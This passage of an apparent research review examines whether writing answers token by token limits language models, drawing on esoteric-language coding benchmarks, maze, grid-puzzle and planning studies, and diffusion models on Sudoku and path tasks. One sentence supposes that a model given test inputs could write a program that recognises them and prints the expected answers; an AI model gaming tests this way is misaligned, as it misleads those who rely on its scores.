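- interpreter feedback, where the model sees how its program ran and can rewrite it up to five times
- a critic, where a second call to a model also comments on the failed program in words
- a planner, where one call writes the algorithm in pseudocode, another translates it and a third diagnoses failures

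The models were told to output only code, and their responses were limited to 32,000 tokens. But some of the models reason before they answer, so they didn't have to start writing the first row immediately. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model, and the "xhigh" in GPT-5.4 xhigh is a setting for how much reasoning it does. The scores are therefore not a clean test of how well models write a grid without a scratchpad.

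### The Befunge-98 scores

The table gives the percentage of the 80 problems that each model solved in Befunge-98, under the names in the May version.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Interpreter feedback | Critic | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 2.5% | 8.8% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 6.2% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.0% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 6.2% | 7.5% |
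| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models solved problems only in the Easy tier. The best model solved nine of the 20 Easy problems, for a score of 11.2% across all 80 problems. In Python and JavaScript, the top models solved all 80, so they could clearly produce the algorithms.

With interpreter feedback, GPT solved nine problems instead of two, o4-mini eight instead of five, and Gemini six instead of four. Like the gains of coding agents in q, these could mean that commitment had been hurting the models, or only that they knew the language poorly. The feedback also includes the six test inputs and their expected outputs, so a model could in principle write a program that recognises those inputs and prints the answers.

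The planner gave the models an algorithm before they wrote any Befunge, but it never beat plain feedback. This is some evidence that the models weren't failing for lack of a general plan. However, pseudocode doesn't specify which column the return path will use, and the argument about writing order is mostly about decisions of that kind.

### Comparing the grid with the linear languages

Models did best in Befunge-98 even though its programs are laid out on a grid, so a grid is probably not the main thing that makes a language hard for them. The repository counts below are for public GitHub projects tagged with the language's name.

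| Language | Layout | Repositories | Best score with any prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Befunge-98 | grid | 86 | 11.2% |
| Brainfuck | linear | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Shakespeare | linear | 11 | 2.5% |
| Unlambda | linear | 25 | 1.2% |
| Whitespace | linear | 125 | 0% |

So models can fail almost completely in a linear language too, and they don't always score worse in a two-dimensional one. A two-dimensional layout could still lower scores a lot, since the five languages differ in so many other ways that comparing them doesn't isolate its effect.

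Befunge's instructions are much more convenient than Brainfuck's. In Befunge, `&` reads an integer and `.` prints one, so `&&+.@` adds two integers. (An exact comparison of the output might reject the space that `.` prints after the number.) Brainfuck reads and prints single characters. To add 5 and 7, a program has to convert each digit into a number, add them, and convert the result back into the characters 1 and 2. Eight of the 20 Easy problems need such conversions, and Sharma and Chopra found that these eight accounted for most of the Brainfuck failures among the coding agents they tested in March. On their project website, they attribute Befunge's lead to its similarity to other languages that keep their numbers on a stack. If they are right, the agents did well in Befunge because it uses a stack, despite its two-dimensional layout.

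The solved programs may also have made little use of the grid. Here is the "Hello World!" program that Sharma and Chopra give as a reference solution:

```
"!dlroW olleH">:#,_@
```

The quotation marks put the letters on the stack, in reverse so that the H comes off first. The pointer then moves back and forth between the `>` and the underscore, printing one letter on each trip back. The `#` makes it skip the next cell, so it runs the colon only on the way right and the comma only on the way left. The loop fits on one row, so there is no second row to align. The published scores don't separate programs like this from ones that spread over several rows. Most of the problems where a programmer would naturally want several rows are in the higher tiers, where every model scored zero in every language. Two-dimensional layout could therefore carry a large penalty that these scores don't show.

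Whitespace is a poor linear control, because a score of 0% seems to reflect models' difficulty in producing a wholly invisible answer more than anything about linear code. Sharma and Chopra report that models usually added visible text to their Whitespace programs, such as an English introduction or a code fence, the row of three backticks that marks the start of code in a chat. The benchmark's interpreter rejects a program at the first visible character. Standard Whitespace treats visible characters as comments, although the spaces in an English introduction would still count as code. Sharma and Chopra checked that the models' tokenizers can represent correct Whitespace programs, so the models could in principle have written them.

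Results with coding agents support this reading. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six agents the same problems along with files and an interpreter. Whitespace became every agent's best language, or tied for best. The agent built on GPT-5.4 xhigh solved all 80 problems in Befunge-98 too.

Brainfuck is a fairer comparison, since models can write programs that its interpreter accepts. The best score in Brainfuck was five problems out of 80, against nine in Befunge. That difference could easily be chance, and Brainfuck also has harder instructions, so we can't tell how Befunge's grid affects the score.

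### How the programs failed

Sharma and Chopra sorted the failed programs into those that the interpreter rejected, those that stopped with an error while running, and those that ran but printed the wrong output. In Whitespace and Unlambda, the interpreter rejected 90–100% of the attempts. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it rejected only 15–20%, while 35–60% ran but gave a wrong answer. Models had evidently learned much of the syntax of these two languages without being able to write correct programs in them. The wrong turns at branches in Befunge are typical of programs that run but give a wrong answer.

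On the project website, by contrast, 93.4% of the Befunge failures are runtime errors, which Sharma and Chopra attribute to infinite loops. The March paper's breakdown covers a single model given no examples, so the two sets of figures may describe different programs. Still, it matters which is right, because an infinite loop looks more like the result of a broken return path than a wrong number does.

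Even then, an infinite loop in Befunge is weak evidence of a layout error. The pointer wraps round at the edges, so almost any program whose pointer misses the `@` runs forever, including a one-row program that misuses the underscore. A code fence above the program, which models did add in Whitespace, would also cause an infinite loop, because the pointer would start on the fence's row and nothing there would stop it or send it down. Unless the grader removed the fences, some correct programs could have failed this way. Brainfuck programs would have been less affected, since Brainfuck ignores backticks.

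Looking at where the wrong turns occur would be more informative. If writing order causes them, models should make more mistakes when they send the pointer down to a row they haven't written yet than when they send it up to one they have. If models just recall the instructions incorrectly, the direction shouldn't matter much. Sharma and Chopra have said they will release the models' raw outputs, which would let others check this.

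Sharma and Chopra left out code-generation methods that run the program after each new line and show the model the result, partly because a single Befunge row has no meaning independent of the others. For example, the first row of the countdown from five is correct, but when run on its own it prints 5 and then gets stuck on the `v`, because there is no row below. A model writing Befunge often can't test its early rows until it has written the later ones, whereas a programmer can usually learn something useful by running the first half of a Python script.

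This is a disadvantage of writing a grid row by row, but Sharma and Chopra give it as a reason for omitting a method, not to explain the scores. They make a similar point about Brainfuck, where a loop is invalid until its closing bracket is written. Some single rows do work on their own, as the "Hello World!" program shows.

### Printing words and writing loops

An older test included problems that are harder to fit on one row. In *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked six models from 2024 to write Befunge programs that print a two-letter word, list the first few Fibonacci numbers or calculate a factorial. The prompts included the full rules of the language and examples with explanations.

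| Model | Printing, 1 example | Printing, 10 examples | Fibonacci | Factorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 93% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 15% | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 8% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o1 | 70% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

To print "hi", a model has to write the letters in reverse, as in `"ih",,@`. Most models learned to do this after seeing a few examples. This is a very small reversal, but it shows that models can write something backwards when they have all of it in advance.

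The models failed on the problems that need a loop, and so usually a return path, which is where the argument about writing order predicts trouble. The same two problems are in EsoLang-Bench's Medium tier, where again no model solved them by prompting alone. Even o1, a reasoning model that could have worked out the layout in its scratchpad, scored zero on both.

But models also did very badly on harder problems in a linear language. When Han and colleagues ran similar tests in Brainfuck, o1 scored 1% on sorting five elements and every other model scored zero. On the printing task, GPT-4o with ten examples succeeded 13% of the time in Brainfuck and 100% in Befunge, presumably because a Befunge program can quote the word, while a Brainfuck program has to build each letter's character code by arithmetic. In both studies, the difficulty of the instructions had an effect that layout can't explain,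 but the effect of layout remains uncertain.

Qwen's results differ oddly between the two studies. With ten examples, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder wrote working Befunge programs for 74% of the two-letter words. A year later, Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, solved no EsoLang-Bench problems in Befunge with any of the five prompting methods, not even printing "Hello World!". The studies used different problems and prompts, and the first gave ten examples rather than three, but the contrast makes a formatting problem such as the code fence more plausible.

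### Can we rely on the scores?

The March version of EsoLang-Bench gives results for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. The May version lists GPT-5.4 xhigh, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 instead, but all 125 scores in the main tables are the same, including the 75 for these three models. Many of the scores are zeros, which might well repeat, but GPT's five Befunge scores are also identical to the decimal point. New runs with newer models would hardly ever produce this. Most likely, only the names changed, and it isn't clear which names are right.

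The description of the prompts also changed. The March prompt templates include the test cases, while the May version describes them as withheld from the initial prompt. If Sharma and Chopra had rerun the models without the test cases, we would expect at least some scores to change.

Two smaller discrepancies concern Befunge. Kimi's score with interpreter feedback is 0% in the main table, but an appendix lists two problems as solved. The list of few-shot examples consists of three problems that also count towards the score, although Sharma and Chopra write elsewhere that the examples don't give away solutions. If the list were accurate, any model could have scored 3.8% by copying. Qwen and Kimi scored less than that, so either they failed to copy a program included in their prompts or, more probably, the list is wrong.

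This casts little doubt on the main finding that models solved very few of these problems when they had to answer with a program and had no tools. o4-mini, which has the same name in both versions, reached 10% at best. But the scores aren't a reliable way to compare one generation of models with the next. They also don't show that tools raised GPT-5.4's score from 11.2% to 100%, because the lower figure may belong to GPT-5.2. The Python and Befunge scores may also come from different models, because the Python results first appeared in May, under the new names.

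Sharma and Chopra promised an update on 1 November 2026 that could settle some of this, with at least 40 new private problems and new runs of every model they had reported. They may also add a language. One candidate is Piet, in which programs are coloured images and the pointer moves across them in two dimensions. No results from the update seem to have come out by early December 2026.

### The experiment nobody has run

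The low Befunge scores have four main explanations. Models may have seen too little of the language, its instructions may be awkward, models may lose track of a two-dimensional layout, or having to write the first row first may lower their scores.

Sharma and Chopra favour scarce data as the explanation for the low scores. They point out that AI systems have won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and made progress on open problems in mathematics, and that models write good code in moderately rare languages such as Rust. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't push scores down to single digits. This shows that the 80 problems aren't too hard, which the Python scores had already shown, but not that models would write good Befunge if they had seen more of it. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma and Chopra call the deliberately strange syntax a more important cause than scarcity.

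The repository counts don't fit the scarcity explanation neatly either. Brainfuck has over 20 times as many repositories as Befunge, but its best score is lower. Sharma and Chopra class Whitespace as scarcer than Befunge, although Whitespace has more repositories. Tagging a repository is optional, so these counts are only a rough guide to what was in the models' training data.

Sharma and Chopra accept that they can't establish the cause without a controlled experiment. They suggest inventing a small language, matching the complexity of its syntax, and varying how much of it a model sees in training. This would measure the effect of scarce training data. To measure the effect of layout, we would need linear and grid versions of the same language, with the same amount of training on each.

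The grid form could be a simplified Befunge. In the linear form, named labels and jumps would replace the arrows, so the countdown might be:

```
5 again: copy print 1 subtract copy jump-if-not-zero again stop
```

A conventional program could translate thousands of programs from one form to the other. Researchers would then train two copies of the same model, one on each form, and test both on the same new problems. The instructions, algorithms and number of training programs would be the same, so a lower score on the grid would be due to its layout. The linear version still requires some lookahead, since the model writes `again:` before the jump that returns to it. The grid also requires the model to line up columns and keep paths clear.

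This still wouldn't separate the effect of layout from that of writing order. To do that, two more copies of the model could write the grid as a list of characters with their row and column numbers. One would list the cells row by row, and the other would list them in the order in which the pointer first reaches them, with any unreached cells at the end. Both lists would contain the same entries, and neither model would have to count spaces. If the model that follows the pointer did better, the advantage would have to come from the order. If the two did equally well and both beat the model that writes a plain grid, that model's difficulty would more likely be losing track of columns, a problem like the one Wen and colleagues found in copying.

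## How well do models handle mazes, grid puzzles and drawings?

A model may fail at Befunge because it doesn't know the language. Mazes, coloured grids and simple pictures avoid this problem because their rules usually fit in a short prompt. A model can still misread a grid given as text, fail to find the solution, or find it and then make mistakes writing it out row by row. Those writing mistakes are the most directly relevant to whether output order limits models. Failing to find the solution is also relevant when a model has to answer at once, because it must then search while it writes.

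### Drawing with code

The search for picture layouts inside language models was part of AM-Bench, a larger benchmark that Nedungadi and colleagues released in August 2026. Eight models wrote drawing programs for its 24×24 canvas, and all of them work only with text and code. They were two sizes each of Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 2 and GLM-4, plus CodeLlama 34B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In the translation task, the prompt gives the position, size and colour of every shape, such as a red circle of radius 10 centred on row 12, column 12. The prompt doesn't label the circle as a sun, so the model can't rely on a familiar drawing. For each shape, the score is the area where the intended and drawn versions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Random placement scores 0.07 on average and a perfect drawing scores 1. The median was 1 for all eight models, and the lowest average was 0.93.

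In the layout task, the prompt describes something like a traffic light or a sitting cat, and the model decides where everything goes. Two models that can read images rated the drawings from 0 to 5. The stricter judge's averages ranged from 3.57 for GLM-4 32B to 1.75 for CodeLlama 34B. The other judge scored about a point higher but ranked the models in the same order. CodeLlama had averaged 0.98 on translation, so it could write the code but was poor at deciding what to draw where.

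Nedungadi and colleagues then had the models draw the same 150 prompts in SVG, a text format for images that is common on the web. They converted the SVG pictures to 24×24 before scoring them, so that sharper images wouldn't have an advantage. The average score still rose by 0.37 points. CodeLlama gained 0.76, while Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gained 0.09, which could be chance.

The models wrote both formats from left to right, and in both they could add shapes in any order by giving coordinates. The gain therefore came from the format, not the writing order. A low score in one format can't by itself show that writing order is the problem, because the same model may score higher in another format that it also writes from left to right.

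Nedungadi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen a lot of SVG in training, whereas the canvas commands were new to them. But the SVG instructions also offered more tools, including ellipses, outlines, curves and repeating tiles. The canvas instructions described only filled shapes, and in a side test on icons, models drew rings as solid discs. Some of the gain may have come from the extra tools.

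Comparing drawing code with a plain grid of characters would give better evidence about the effect of writing row by row. Code can draw a circle with one command, but on a character grid the model has to write the circle's top edge first and continue the shape correctly in every later row. Nedungadi tried both in an earlier art project and reports that shapes on the character grid drift and tear apart, which he attributes to the one-dimensional order of tokens. However, the project gives no measurements, and the errors could also come from having to keep count of columns.

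Misunderstanding a request can also look like poor spatial ability. In *From Templates to Natural Language*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen had models write code to place screws, washers and other parts on an 8×8 board. On boards with repeated patterns, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 98% of the time with instructions generated from templates but 60% with instructions written by people. The boards were the same, so the wording must have caused the difference. A person following the human-written instructions succeeded 76% of the time.

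### Finding a way through a maze

*MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) tested eight models on mazes from 5×5 to 15×15, with five mazes of each size. At each step, the model chose one move. The prompt gave its position, the goal, the distance to the wall in each direction and a record of everywhere it had been, but never a map. The table shows the size of the largest maze each model solved when prompted in English and when prompted in Icelandic.

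| Model | English | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 15×15 | 15×15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12×12 | 8×8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11×11 | 8×8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11×11 | 8×8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8×8 | 8×8 |
| GPT-4o | 8×8 | 8×8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8×8 | 7×7 |
| GPT-4o mini | none | none |

OpenAI's o3 solved every maze in the main test. In extra runs, it solved a 30×30 maze but failed a 40×40 one. All the failures in the main test were loops, in which a model kept returning to the same cell until it reached the limit of ten visits. The models rarely walked into walls.

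These failures are weak evidence that writing left to right limits the models. The models didn't have to read or write a grid, and they could back out of a dead end, so an early mistake wasn't permanent. They seem to have made poor use of the record of where they had been. Writing order also doesn't explain the lower scores in Icelandic, since translating the prompt didn't change the mazes or the order of the moves.

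Newer models do much better when they can reason before answering. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *From Pixels to BFS*, gave models 100 mazes as images, mostly between 5×5 and 13×13, and asked for the shortest route as a list of moves. GPT-5.5 solved 15 without reasoning, 92 with a little reasoning and 96 with a medium amount. Without reasoning, it solved all eight mazes that had few or no walls, but only two of the 15 in which about a quarter of the cells were walls. It could evidently read the images, so its main difficulty was finding the route.

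The argument about writing order predicts this result for a model that has to write the first move before it has found the route. But we would expect the same result if the network does too little computation per token to search a maze. The answer format in Rodríguez Salgado, which lists the length of the shortest route before the route itself, may also have made the task harder. If the models filled in the answer in that order, they had to count moves they hadn't written yet. Swapping the two fields would be an easy way to test the effect of output order.

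On ten 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning answered four correctly, and three of those had no route. It ran out of tokens on two others. On three more, it gave the correct length but a route that the grader rejected. The model may have found a correct route and made a mistake writing it down. However, the grader's list included at most 50 shortest routes per maze, so it could also have rejected a correct route that wasn't on the list.

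Rodríguez Salgado isolated the effect of reading the maze by replacing the images with correct text grids. Claude Opus 4.7 then solved 90 mazes instead of 31, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 80 instead of 2. The amount of reasoning was the same with both inputs. Text was much easier than images for these models, the reverse of what Lo and colleagues found with models they had trained themselves.

Models also find some text descriptions of a maze easier than others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, described the same mazes either as a list of connected cells or as a grid of characters. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning step by step, solved 86% of 5×5 mazes from the list but only 34% from the grid. It wrote its answer as a list of coordinates in both cases, so the output format doesn't explain the difference. The list states which cells are connected, whereas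 the model has to work out vertical neighbours from a grid. The exact percentages are less reliable, because a route counted as correct only if it matched the stored answer, and some mazes had more than one valid route.

Scores on text mazes have risen quickly. *GraphWalk* (2026) gave seven older OpenAI models, up to o4-mini, complete 10×10 mazes as text, and they failed to find even valid routes. Opus 4.7 did much better, scoring 90 out of 100, though on a different set of mazes.

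Mazes with unfamiliar rules remain hard. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) reports that two recent frontier models solved 18 of 100 runs through mazes shown as images, while three other models solved 6 of 150. Long routes affected the two recent models much less than the other three, but neither solved a maze containing a switch. They mainly had trouble discovering what objects did, which has little to do with writing order. The mazes had no text version, so poor perception could also have contributed.

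### ARC-AGI grids

In the first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark, a model has to answer with a grid rather than a list of moves. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A language model usually receives the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

In 2025, the winning competition entry scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top score in the results published on 4 December 2026 was 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%.

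These scores don't necessarily show that the models can write grids well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Its language models write and test programs that transform the grids, and another stage then inspects the solutions and revises the output grids. A program can calculate the bottom row before the top one, so a model that writes a program doesn't have to produce the answer in row order. The revision stage can also correct early mistakes.

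Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a much smaller transformer from scratch to write the answer directly, continuing each input grid with its output grid one token at a time. The model's position encoding represents the two-dimensional layout, much like the one that helped Wen and colleagues' models copy text. It solved 44% of the public tasks in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde reports that the ARC-AGI-1 score matches those of HRM and TRM, two small networks that fill in the whole grid at once and then refine it. If writing left to right were a severe handicap on these grids, we might expect Vakde's model to score lower than the other two. But the three systems also differ in other ways, so some other advantage could be making up for a handicap from writing order.

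The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of two-dimensional games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026 in a set-up that let it carry notes forward. Faisal reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but with a special adapter from its developer.

Here too, a low score can have a cause unrelated to writing order. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's scores tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history once that history became long. The model still wrote from left to right, so much of its earlier difficulty must have come from losing track of what it had done and learned.

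### Stacking blocks

PlanBench tests planning without a grid. In its best-known task, Blocksworld, a model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The answer is a list of actions in order. Early language models often failed with more than a few blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes this to the need to keep track of the blocks over many steps and recover from moves that make a necessary action impossible.

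Current models have largely solved the original tests. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without outside help, averaged about 97% on four PlanBench task sets, including a version of Blocksworld with disguised names.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, point out that PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks. They created new problems with up to 477 blocks, and problems from seven other planning domains. The table shows how many problems each system solved, including results for two domains set on grids. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program, solved the most problems of the three planners they tested.

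| Solver | Blocksworld (45) | Sokoban (45) | Floortile (45) | All eight domains (360) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 205 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 15 | 25 | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 22 | 21 | 234 |

When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name with random characters, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems. It often identified Blocksworld from its structure, so some of its success could come from familiarity with the domain.

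Blocksworld also needs less lookahead than it seems to. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. The first step doesn't require planning how to build the later stacks, and the test accepted any valid plan, however long. Finding the shortest plan would require more lookahead, but Corrêa and colleagues didn't test that.

Mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent, because a player who pushes a box into the wrong corner can't get it out again. GPT-5 and Gemini solved fewer Sokoban problems than Scorpion Maidu. Permanent mistakes alone don't explain the scores, because they can also happen in Floortile, where robots paint a floor and can't step on painted tiles, and Gemini did better than Scorpion Maidu on that task. The newer models could also reason at length before answering. Gemini sometimes used all 65,536 tokens allowed, so it didn't have to choose its first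 action before searching for a plan.

### Which experiments isolate row order?

None of the measured comparisons isolates the effect of writing a grid row by row. The table shows what the experiments do separate.

| Task | Reading a grid | Finding a solution | Writing it in row order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Bench | no grid to read | isolated by comparing translation with layout | not required, since models write code |
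| Mazes | isolated by changing the input format | partly isolated by switching reasoning on and off | not required, since models list moves or cells |
| ARC-AGI-1 and 2 | not isolated | not isolated | required for direct answers, but not isolated |
| PlanBench | no grid to read | the main difficulty, but not isolated | not required, since models list actions |

A cleaner test would be easy to run with mazes. Researchers could give a model a maze as a list of connected cells, switch off its reasoning, and ask for the coordinates of every cell on the shortest route, once in order from start to goal and once from the top row to the bottom. Both answers would contain the same cells, and neither would require the model to read or draw a grid. The row-by-row list may begin with a cell from the middle of the route, so the model would need to know much of the route before writing anything. If it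 did worse on that list, we could attribute the difference to output order.

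## Do models that fill in tokens in any order plan better?

Researchers can also study writing order with masked diffusion models, which choose the order in which they fill in blanks. Such a model could leave the hard first cell of a Sudoku until filling in the other cells has made it easy. These models beat left-to-right ones on several planning tasks. But they are also trained differently and can use text on both sides of a blank, so a higher score doesn't by itself show that order is responsible.

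### How masked diffusion works

Training starts from a finished text. The training program picks a masking level t between 0 and 1 at random, then replaces each token with a blank with probability t. The network reads the damaged text and predicts the original token at every blank. In the form that Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) give in *The Flexibility Trap*, the loss for one damaged text is

L = −(1/t) × Σ log p(correct token | damaged text),

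where the sum covers only the blanks. Dividing by t stops lightly masked texts, which have few blanks, from counting for too little.

A Sudoku with four empty cells shows how this works:

```
. . 3 4
3 4 1 2
. . 4 3
4 3 2 1
```

The cells can be completed with 1 2 in the upper pair and 2 1 in the lower pair, or the other way round. Suppose both completions are equally common in the training data. When all four cells are blank, the network can do no better than give each digit a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 4 × 0.69, or 2.77. If t is 0.5 and only the upper pair is blank, the lower pair determines the missing digits. A network that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9 then has a loss of 2 × (0.105 + 0.105), or 0.42. The network has to learn to fill in the blanks for all 15 ways of blanking at least one of the four cells, while a left-to-right model has to learn only four predictions.

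To write an answer, the model starts with every cell blank, and its network predicts all of them. A program fills in one or more cells and runs the network again. If the program first puts a 1 in the top left corner, the network can then predict the other three cells with certainty, so the program can fill them all in the second round. A standard masked diffusion model never changes a cell it has filled, but it can choose when to fill each one.

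Filling several cells at once is risky when they depend on each other, because the network gives a separate probability for each cell and none for combinations. If the program draws all four digits in the first round, only two of the 16 equally likely results are valid. If it draws two digits, they fit together half the time.

The program also needs a rule for choosing which cell to fill next. It can choose at random or by confidence. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures of confidence: the probability of a cell's most likely digit, and the margin between the probabilities of its two most likely digits. In each case, the program picks the cell with the highest value. Suppose the network gives 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each in one cell, and in another gives 7 a probability of 0.48 and four other digits 0.13 each. The first rule picks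 the first cell, even though 1 and 2 are equally likely there. The margin rule picks the second cell, because 7 is much more likely than any other digit.

### Countdown, Sudoku and paths

*Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave the first strong evidence that diffusion models plan better. One of its tasks was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it could make 14 from 97, 38, 3 and 17 by writing 97−38=59, 59−17=42, 42/3=14. The paper's diffusion model was trained with extra weight on hard tokens, and it first filled in the tokens it was most confident about. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

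| Model | Parameters | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, from scratch | 6 million | 94.1% | 31.9% | 4.3% |
| Left-to-right, from scratch | 85 million | 95.9% | 45.8% | 5.1% |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 13 billion | 96.5% | 51.1% | 7.4% |
| Diffusion | 6 million | 98.1% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| Diffusion | 85 million | 99.5% | 91.5% | 46.6% |

The left-to-right model's mistakes seem to come from committing too early. On four-number problems, it got the arithmetic wrong in 0.2% of first equations, 7.2% of second equations and 48.9% of last equations. Given 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87, it wrote 51−40=11, then 16×4=64, then 11+64=87. The first two equations are true but leave no way to reach 87, so the model ended with a false one. A correct answer starts with 16/4=4.

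However, the choice of order accounts for only a small part of the diffusion model's lead. The model still solved 85.6% of four-number problems when it filled the blanks in random order, and 75% when it filled them all in a single round, compared with 45.8% for the left-to-right model. An answer written in one round has no order, so most of the lead on this task must come from the network's training or design.

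The six-million-parameter diffusion model solved all 1,000 Sudoku test puzzles. A left-to-right model solved 20.7%, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA solved 32.9% after fine-tuning. But these puzzles seem to have been easy. Kim and colleagues point out that a diffusion model of the same size, using the highest-probability rule, solved only 18.5% of the puzzles in their own collection.

Ye and colleagues also used a path task in which a false route could branch off at different points, so that writing the answer backwards wouldn't make every case easy. With 50,000 training examples, a three-layer diffusion model solved every case. A left-to-right model of the same size succeeded only when it had to look no more than one node ahead. Enlarging it to 1.5 billion parameters didn't fix this, but a fine-tuned LLaMA with seven billion parameters solved every case.

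### Working backwards from the goal

Trainin and colleagues investigated why diffusion models need far fewer examples to learn the path-star task. They recorded the order in which a trained model filled in the routes for 20,000 test graphs. The model started at the goal and worked back to the start, so each step took only one lookup.

Two control experiments support this explanation. A left-to-right model that learned to write the route in reverse needed about as many examples as the diffusion model. When both models had to give only the first node after the start, the diffusion model needed as many examples as the left-to-right one. The diffusion model's advantage on this task therefore comes from the order in which it fills in the route, and disappears when it can't use the rest of the route as intermediate steps. Trainin and colleagues conclude that the diffusion model hasn't learned to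 look ahead, because it has found an order that makes this unnecessary.

Trainin and colleagues also built a second kind of graph, with a junction at each end of the route, and gave the model a node in the middle. The model started there and worked outwards in both directions, so it isn't limited to working backwards. On these graphs, a left-to-right model trained on reversed routes would still meet a junction at its first step.

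The method becomes much less accurate when the model fills in too many nodes at once. On routes of 20 nodes, average accuracy per node was 99.96% when the model filled one node per round, 99.6% with two, 75.6% with four and 35.6% with eight.

Diffusion models usually divide long outputs into blocks and complete the blocks from left to right. When Trainin and colleagues split a ten-node route into two blocks, the model filled the first block forwards and the second mostly backwards. A model writing a large Befunge program in blocks would have to finish the first rows before starting the later ones, so it would lose much of the freedom to choose the order of cells that it needs for long return paths.

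### Is it diffusion or a good order?

A left-to-right model can also fill a grid in any order if it names each cell as it goes. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained a 42-million-parameter transformer to solve Sudoku by writing the row, column and digit for each cell. They used 1.8 million puzzles that a conventional solver could complete with seven common strategies and no guessing. The model solved 7.2% of test puzzles when the training answers ran from the top left to the bottom right, about 1% when the cells came in random order, and 87.2% when they came in the order in which the solver had filled them.

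This model still wrote one token after another and never went back. Beam search, which here kept the five most promising partial answers at each step, raised its score to 94.2%. Its main difficulty was choosing the next cell. It filled 94.2% of cells correctly without hints and 99.0% when the solver told it which cell to fill next. The same hints raised the cell accuracy of the model trained in random order by only about three percentage points, to 54.6%. A good order therefore helped much more during training than as hints to a model trained without it.

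Kim and colleagues compared diffusion models with this left-to-right model on the same collection. The harder puzzles in the table need guessing or a strategy that doesn't appear in the training set.

| Model | Parameters | Order | Standard puzzles | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 42 million | without the solver's order | 9.7% | not given |
| Left-to-right | 42 million | solver's order | 87.2% | 32.6% |
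| Diffusion | 6 million | random | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Diffusion | 6 million | highest probability | 18.5% | 9.4% |
| Diffusion | 6 million | largest margin | 89.5% | 49.9% |

On standard Sudoku puzzles, a good order explains nearly all of the gain. Both kinds of model solve fewer than 10% of puzzles without a good order and almost 90% with one. The diffusion model's main advantage is that it finds the order itself. It trained on ordinary solved grids, whereas the left-to-right model needed a solver to order the cells. The diffusion model also did better on harder puzzles, with a seventh of the parameters. Kim and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in many patterns of blanks taught it more about Sudoku.

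The effect was smaller on Zebra puzzles, in which clues about a row of people determine who lives in which house, owns which pet and so on. The left-to-right model solved 80.3% without a solver's order and 91.2% with one. The diffusion model solved 76.9% in random order and 98.5% with the highest-probability rule.

In Sudoku and the path-star task, the gain comes mainly from the order in which the model fills in tokens, while in Countdown it comes mainly from something else about the diffusion model. Huang and colleagues solved small path-star graphs by changing only the training, so changing the order isn't the only remedy even where it helps.

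### Do larger diffusion models keep the advantage?

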